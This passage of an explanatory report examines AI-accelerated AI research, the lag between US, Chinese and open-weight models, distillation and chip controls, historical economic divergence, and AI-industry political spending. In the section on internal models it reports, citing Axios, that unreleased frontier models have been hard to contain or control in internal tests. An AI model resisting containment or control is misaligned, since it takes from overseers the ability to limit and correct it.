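If both countries learned from all the factories in the world, their costs would fall equally fast and the ratio would stay at 2. The same learning curve can therefore make one country dominant or leave shares unchanged, depending on how much B can copy. A's curve is hyperbolic, so its stock would become infinite during year five.

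### AI that improves AI

AI companies can also create a feedback loop without building factories. If AI finds better algorithms, the same chips can do more research, which leads to still better algorithms. In Trammell and Korinek's equation, this loop accelerates if each doubling of research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency (λ > β).

Suppose, for simplicity, that doubling research effort always doubles the speed of progress at that moment (λ = 1), and that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite.

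| Field | Doublings of technology per doubling of research effort | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 4 times as long |
| Whole economy, allowing for the falling average ability of researchers | 3/5 | 1.6 times as long |
| Break-even | 1 | the same |
| Computer chips | 5 | 0.57 times as long |

The middle estimate is relevant because a company can run copies of its best AI researcher, while a country that trains more human scientists has to recruit less able ones. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Davidson found that the computing power needed for many abilities has halved roughly every year. This efficiency has grown a little faster than the number of AI researchers, which puts software just above break-even. The margin is small and could easily disappear, since some of the progress may have come from the growing computing power available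 for experiments in those years rather than from the researchers' own efforts.

AI research might also depend on the rest of the economy. An AI that had learned everything on the internet might need records of people doing their jobs, or results from new factories, before it could improve much further. In that case, its progress would speed up only if the wider economy did.

Even below break-even, automating research could cause a large one-time surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. They assume that a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 10¹⁶, the lowest of Restrepo's figures, the same chips could run only one million, but the stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months.

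### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

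The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

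Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows as before, doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers' work is now about ten times as fast.

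Anthropic's staff estimate about twelvefold, but this agreement adds little evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and had found in previous research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's findings. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress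 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening so soon had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

When they extended the recent trend in AI's research judgement, they got July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028, and keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate gave February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company.

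The group's forecasting record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By their own account, their later forecasts underestimated progress.

A doubled pace doesn't prove that the software loop is above break-even. AI could speed up research a lot, after which the pace could hold steady or even slow as discoveries get harder. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising while computing power grew no faster than before. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

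### Why growth might stay ordinary

Automation could continue for decades without producing explosive growth. In a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek describe, output requires many different tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. In the model's most extreme form, when machines are abundant and people still do a fraction h of the tasks, output is proportional to L/h, where L is the number of workers. Automating half of the remaining tasks doubles output, because the same number of workers can concentrate on half as many tasks. If each halving takes 20 years, output grows only 3.5% a year.

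Binder draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks. But this works only if the people whose jobs disappear can do the work that is left. A former lorry driver could learn to inspect building sites fairly quickly, but very few people could help design ASML's chipmaking machines.

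Most forecasts by economists are much closer to ordinary growth than to yearly doubling. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* discusses a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts expected rapid AI progress, compared with slow progress, to add only about 1.5% to GDP growth over 2025–2050. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can navigate any home.

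Cunningham, an economist, thinks such forecasts are hard to reconcile with standard models if AI can really do everything people do. Slow adoption alone wouldn't explain them. Suppose potential output doubled every year, but actual output closed only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output would be 32 times as high, and actual output would still have more than doubled. Much of the disagreement may come from the word "most" in the survey, since in Aghion's model a few tasks that only people can do are enough to keep growth ordinary.

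Economic data up to 2025 support the sceptics. Nordhaus had proposed several signs that explosive growth was under way, and Trammell and Korinek report that none had appeared. Growth was not increasing, information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply, and capital and labour were still gross complements. Separately, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that large language models had brought only modest productivity gains.

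This is good evidence that no general acceleration had begun by 2025. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because AI could improve rapidly inside a few companies before it had much effect on GDP. Trammell and Korinek point out that economic data would give little warning under theories in which AI research takes off first, though this also makes those theories hard to disprove in advance.

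### Computing capacity is already doubling quickly

The world's AI computing capacity has grown faster than any of these estimates for an automated economy. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year. If growth sped up with size, it should have become faster as the industry grew.

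Better use of the chips makes up for some of this. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But supply may still hold AI back. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Chips don't yet make more chips without people, so this growth comes mostly from companies spending more. By Roth's figures, large American technology companies are spending about 0.6% of world output on AI this year. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, as Forethought estimates, then spending must rise by about 77% a year for the amount of computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, spending would exceed today's world output in about nine years. Long before then, computing capacity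 could keep growing this fast only if the factories and power stations behind it grew as fast.

The chips are also unevenly distributed. According to Stewart, 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the software loop is above break-even, American companies would enter it with about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, not counting what each side rents abroad.

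## How quickly do those behind catch up?

In AI, copying has been quick so far. The best models that anyone can download are a few months behind the best ones that companies sell, and Chinese models lag American ones by about half a year. Countries have taken much longer to catch up with the leaders of the Industrial Revolution. Some needed two generations, and most still haven't caught up.

### How far behind the followers are

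By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model released by then and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

In the four-month figure, an open model can count as having caught up with a closed one despite a slightly lower score, because the scores are uncertain. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a slightly lower score than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, but Kimi might have been as good. If an open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

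Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the lag for Chinese models and the lag for open-weight models are increasingly measured on the same models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, gets similar results. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The gap varied greatly between tests. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

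| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Exploiting flaws in a browser engine | 21% | 41% | 57% |

In mathematics, all three models answer nearly everything, so the test can't show which is best. CAISI keeps its program-rewriting test private, so developers can't train for it as they can for public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the gap is just as wide on the browser test, which is public. This suggests that easy tests hide more of the gap than training for the test does.

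Easy tests may also explain why some comparisons find hardly any gap. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) summarises Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. A 3% difference in scores could represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

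Open models trailed the leading models in hacking ability by six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months in 2025. The lag seems smaller in programming. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* places Z.ai's next model roughly at the frontier on benchmarks for coding agents. A customer who only needs software written may therefore have little reason to pay for the leading model, while an army planning cyberattacks might pay a great deal for a six-month lead.

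### The same lag, a wider gap

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step before answering, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this ability have improved by six points a year. A model seven months behind is 3.5 points below the best if progress is six points a year, and about eight points below if it is 14. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was also eight points.

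The effect on output could be far larger, as in Davidson's example of a 14-year head start between countries. If the useful work that a developer's AI can do doubles every d months and a rival is L months behind, the leader's output is

2^(L/d)

times the rival's. The table uses a lag of six months.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
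| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, a follower six months behind would have to cut its lag to about two weeks to keep the leader's advantage at 1.4 times. Some acceleration may already have happened. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is now improving 1.7 times as fast as it would without its own help. If so, a six-month lag today is equivalent to a ten-month lag at the slower pace.

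Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying speeds up along with invention. Since reasoning models arrived, followers have stayed roughly the same number of months behind leaders, so they must have sped up about as much. But because leaders now improve more each month, the same lag means a wider gap in ability.

### How followers shorten the lag

Followers learn a lot from what leaders publish. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled them at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then published the model and an account of how it was trained, which helped others.

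Staff who change employers also bring knowledge that companies would never publish, such as which expensive experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California law voids most agreements that would stop an engineer from joining a competitor.

Theft could close the gap at once, because a trained model is a set of files. A thief who copied them would have the leader's model without paying to train it, but would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one. Stolen designs could help the thief build it. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

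The most disputed method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer that wants a model to fix software might send 100,000 faulty programs to a rival's model, keep the repairs that work, and train its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than having a weaker model find the repairs by trial and error. But the developer must be able to query the stronger model, and distillation helps more with catching up to a leader than with overtaking one.

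On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

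It is hard to tell from the models themselves who is right. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement entirely to more post-training, in which developers teach a model particular tasks after it has learned from a huge body of text. That post-training could have relied on clever methods, a lot of computing power, or many answers from American models.

A delay at Z.ai provides better evidence. The company missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A single account of one delayed model can't show how much of the catching up depended on distillation, but it suggests that Z.ai had no equally good substitute ready.

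### Chips

Followers also have much less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The US government bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences intended to restrict these rentals too.

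The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 16 and averages ten. The lag for China as a whole would rise by less if other companies released good models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months.

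Chip shortages also give developers a strong reason to use chips more efficiently. Four days after the American rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If such improvements continue, export controls might delay Chinese models by less than one would expect from the difference in chips.

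The controls may matter more for how much AI China can use than for how good its best model is. If a Chinese company matched an American model but had a seventh of the computing power, it could run only a seventh as many copies. Measuring the lag in months misses this difference, which would matter greatly if AI did most of the research and ran most of the factories.

### Models that stay inside the company

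All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use.

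If the best internal model is four months ahead of the best public one, a rival six months behind the public frontier is ten months behind the internal model. The rival also can't query that model to distill it or learn from seeing what it does, so it would have to rely on leaks, theft or its own research. Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much such a gap could matter, since it did much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting browser flaws when only selected organisations could use it.

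The Axios report relies on insiders and doesn't measure the lead in months. The length matters because an internal lead that lasted for years would support Kokotajlo's case far more than one that ended with the next product launch. The report also describes models that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. That could make them less useful, because a company that can't trust a model must limit what it does or pay people to check it. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

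### The Great Divergence

Copying an AI model takes a few months, but copying an industrial economy takes longer because it also requires factories, skilled workers and a government that can maintain basic services. Historians call the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest in the 19th century the Great Divergence. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) describes a world in 1800 where life expectancy was below 40, literacy was rarely above 12% and there was "almost no income gap" between regions.

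In *The World Economy* (2001), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated a larger initial gap, with income per person in the richest region three times that in the poorest in 1820. The ratio rose to nine in 1913 and 15 in 1950. China's share of world output fell from about 33% in 1820 to 9% in 1913 because its output hardly grew while world output almost quadrupled. The American share rose from 2% to 19% over the same period, with US output growing only about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's.

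This is the clearest case in history of some countries outgrowing others, but growth was not the only cause. Britain ruled India and forced China to open its ports, and the United States gained land and millions of immigrants. Maddison's figures for 1820 are also rough, because few governments collected statistics then.

### Have poor countries been catching up?

Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have grown faster on average than the richest for about 75 years. Other economists put the start of this catch-up much later. Lant Pritchett's *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) estimates that the richest country's income per person rose from about nine times the poorest's in 1870 to 45 times in 1990. *Converging to Convergence* (2021), by Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, finds that poor countries were still falling behind on average in the late 1980s and began to catch up only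 around 2000.

How quickly those behind catch up depends partly on whether each country or each person is given equal weight. China and India have more than a third of the world's people and have grown very quickly for decades, so the average person in a poor country began catching up before the average poor country did.

Catching up has also been slow. Kremer and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2015, the gap between the logarithms of poor and rich countries' incomes closed by about 0.7% a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of a rich country's income would at first grow about 1.6 percentage points faster, and after a century it would have about a third of the rich country's income. South Korea caught up much faster, going from about a tenth of American income per person in 1950 to well over half today.

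More recently, many of the poorest countries have stopped catching up. The World Bank's *The Great Reversal* (2024) found that from 2020 to 2024, incomes in half of the 75 poorest countries grew more slowly than incomes in rich countries. The pandemic and high debts explain much of this, so it may not last, but it happened before AI could have had much effect.

### Cheap labour without an advantage

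Poor countries that caught up mostly did so by giving underused workers jobs that used imported machines and methods. Suppose an hour of sewing costs $24 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. A clothing company builds its factory in the poor country, where workers earn wages and learn skills. If a robot could do the same work anywhere for $1 an hour, sewing would cost the same in both countries, and the company might prefer to build near its customers to save on shipping.

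The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI and automation could reverse much of what developing countries had gained from world trade over half a century. They expected the new technologies to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, and to create winner-takes-all markets that favour companies in rich countries.

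Trammell and Patel make the same argument about an economy where machines can replace workers entirely. A country's income per person would then depend on its capital per person, so the income ratio between rich and poor countries would stay roughly what it was when automation arrived. Natural resources would give poor countries only limited help in catching up, because they account for about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

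The ratio between two countries' capital stays fixed only if they reinvest equal fractions of their income. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and a poor country has a tenth of a rich country's capital per person. If the rich country reinvests 30% of its income and the poor one 60%, their capital grows at 6% and 12%, and the poor country catches up in about 42 years. But at first its people would consume only about an eighteenth as much as people in the rich country, instead of the tenth they would consume if both countries reinvested the same fraction.

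Foreign companies could also build automated factories in poor countries, since they would no longer need skilled workers nearby. That would raise those countries' output, but unless their governments taxed the profit, much of it would go abroad, as with Tesla's factory in Shanghai. Poor countries would still lose the advantage of low wages, which attracted factories in the past.

How quickly poor countries catch up depends largely on how complete automation is. While factories still need some human workers, cheap AI could help these countries by doing the work of the engineers, accountants and doctors they lack. A clinic with one nurse and a good AI might treat patients who now travel for a day to see a doctor. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is much stronger for robots that replace factory workers than for software that makes them more productive.

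### Two answers to a second divergence

In January 2026, White House economists and UNDP both asked whether AI would repeat the Great Divergence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* concentrates on the leaders, tracking investment, performance and adoption, and notes that many of these measures double every few months. UNDP is more concerned with people who might not take part at all. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

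The gaps between countries in AI investment, performance and adoption are very different. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to the AI Index figures in Caixin Global, and few governments could match that. The gap in performance is much smaller, at least for countries that can use Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. Use was growing almost twice as fast in the richer group. These figures count anyone who uses a chatbot, so they may understate the gap in heavy use by companies.

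Automating late would leave a country much further behind if economies were growing fast. If output doubled every year, a country that automated three years after an otherwise identical one would produce an eighth as much. UNDP points out that many low-income countries still struggle to provide reliable electricity and broadband, which can take much longer than three years to build. Equipment alone wouldn't be enough. The One Laptop per Child programme delivered computers to schools without trained teachers or good connections, and many of the computers went unused.

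The White House wants the United States to win the AI race through deregulation, new infrastructure and exports of American technology, whereas UNDP wants countries to share the benefits of AI. UNDP proposes that neighbouring countries pool money for computing power, data and models so that they depend less on a few large companies. For example, Southeast Asian countries could build a joint cloud for AI research.

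American AI exports could still help poor countries catch up in some ways. A government that rents an American model can use it in hospitals within a month, while a regional model might take years to build and would probably be worse. But the rent goes to American companies, and the US government could cut off access in a dispute. A free open-weight model would avoid both problems if the country had enough chips and electricity to run it.

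## Does economic weight turn into political and cultural control?

A company or group of owners that began to outgrow everyone else would still have to obey the law. A government could tax its profits, break it up or make it share its technology. But these powers protect other people only if the company or its owners can't use their money to gain control of the government.

### Zingales's loop

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power. A bakery with fifty competitors earns little beyond its costs, and it would have to share the benefit of any favourable law with all fifty. A monopolist has plenty of money for lobbying and keeps the whole benefit. It also has more to fear from politicians because, as ProMarket's summary of the paper explains, a government can take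 part of a monopolist's extra profit without causing it to produce less.

A company can use monopoly profits to gain political power, then use that power to protect its monopoly. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. One of his examples is the East India Company, founded in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. The last of that monopoly, on the tea trade, ended in 1833.

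Companies rarely need to spend much on influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales thinks such small sums are a poor guide to a company's power, because a company that will be around for decades can also offer officials well-paid jobs later. As Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin worked to change a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurer. Citigroup hired him three months after he left office, for $15 million a year.

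The returns on lobbying can be enormous. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz found in 2009 that companies that lobbied for a one-off American tax break saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Companies that lobby for laws that never pass get nothing, so the average return must be much lower.

### Where law and elections can break it

Laws can make it harder to turn profits into influence, for example by limiting campaign donations or the jobs officials may take after leaving office. Voters, independent courts and a free press can stop influence from becoming policy. New technology can also destroy a strong market position, such as the one the rental chain Blockbuster lost to internet video.

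The United States has weakened the loop between economic and political power before. In the late 19th century, railway and oil magnates bribed politicians fairly openly. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and broke up some of the largest financial and electricity groups in the 1930s. These reforms took about four decades by Zingales's account, but a company that doubled in size every year would grow about a thousandfold in one decade.

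Voters also have little power over monopolies in other countries. Akimitsu points out that American antitrust law does not reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain, such as ASML's chipmaking machines and China's gallium refineries. The US government can only put pressure on these suppliers or pay for alternatives at home.

### Does American policy follow the rich?

The best-known evidence that economic weight turns into political control comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. When about a fifth of affluent people supported a change, the government adopted it 18% of the time. When four fifths did, the figure was 45%. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups,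 the views of the average citizen made almost no difference.

The main rebuttal is that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the policies they studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. Deciding those 185 by coin toss would quite often produce a split at least that uneven.

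Gilens has replied that comparing majorities hides differences in how much of each group supports a policy. A policy that 51% of one group and 90% of the other support counts as agreement. But even if he is right about affluent people, we can learn little about billionaires from his data, because "affluent" here means someone with a higher income than 90% of Americans, such as a well-paid dentist.

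Polls also miss many of the decisions companies care about most, such as how a bank should value its derivatives. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins on technical questions that voters ignore, but much less often once voters pay attention. If so, a company could lose every publicized fight and still get most of the rules it wants.

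### AI companies in Washington

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. More than 3,500 people lobbied on it in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts their pay for AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. Spending jumped again in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible tighter regulation, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Zingales's argument predicts this increase, since companies have more reason to lobby when they face greater political threats.

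Individual companies still spend tiny amounts on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million in the second quarter, according to the campaign group Issue One. That was about 0.02% of its revenue, the same fraction that Google spent in 2014.

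AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 0.02% of what large American technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. If they put 1% of that budget into politics instead, they would spend $7.7 billion, about half of the total spent on the 2024 federal elections.

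### The 2026 midterms

Most of the election money went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network.

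Leading the Future did badly. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Gage counts two other competitive general-election races that the network entered, and it lost both. Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Leading the Future's general-election wins came mostly in safe seats. The industry-backed group's biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

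These results suggest that money does not simply turn into votes, but they are a poor test of what money can do. Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Results split by party even among candidates backed by the same group, Public First. All four Democrats Gage lists as its general-election candidates won, while four of the five Republicans lost. The industry's side, which lost, also spent less than the AI groups that favoured regulation, $27.9 million to $44.4 million.

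Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Cryptocurrency companies had used a similar strategy. Their main group, Fairshake, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Spending on safe seats can still buy goodwill from future members of Congress, and the high success rate makes a group look more dangerous to its opponents.

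Companies may gain more from politicians' fear of their election spending than from the votes that spending wins. In 2024, Fairshake, a crypto-funded super PAC, took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown, which showed other politicians what might happen if they opposed the industry. Two years later, crypto companies spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's political groups too, which would make strong AI laws more likely.

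Rich individuals had similar trouble. The billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost his race for governor of Ohio, and Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas. But voters can reject a billionaire's candidate without supporting a tax on billionaires' wealth. A proposed wealth tax in California was also trailing the day after the election (Gioino, 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

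Culpepper's distinction between quiet and loud politics fits all this fairly well. AI had become a loud issue by November, when 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The industry may do much better when officials write the technical rules for any new law. A strict law might even help the largest developers if smaller ones can't afford to comply. Leading the Future makes this argument against regulation, though it has its own reasons to want weak rules.

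### Governments that don't need their people

Elections can restrain the rich only while governments have to respect the results. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites in countries such as Britain gave ordinary people the vote because they feared revolution. A government facing riots could promise higher wages or lower taxes, but people knew it might break the promise once the riots ended. The vote gave them a way to enforce it. Industrial workers were especially threatening because they lived close together in cities, could organise easily and could stop production. After mass protests in 1866, Parliament passed a reform that roughly doubled the British electorate.

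Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, considered in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) whether automation could make democracy rare again. Nearly all large states were autocracies for thousands of years, and democracy became common only in the last two centuries. If industrial economies made it common by raising the value of ordinary people's work, automation could reverse the change by lowering that value.

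In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare states that would get their income from AI with states that get it from oil. A government funded by income taxes gains from schools, roads and reliable courts, because they help its citizens earn more. A government funded by oil needs only enough people to extract and ship it. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet almost three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it could also replace officials and soldiers and wouldn't run out.

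One possible indicator of whether economic weight is turning into political control is where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI raised the share from company taxes to levels like those, governments would depend much less on their citizens' wages.

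But oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same amount per person from natural resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite for this comparison, think the difference depends on whether rulers feel threatened by their people. Oman's ruler had recently faced a rebellion, which gave him more reason to build clinics.

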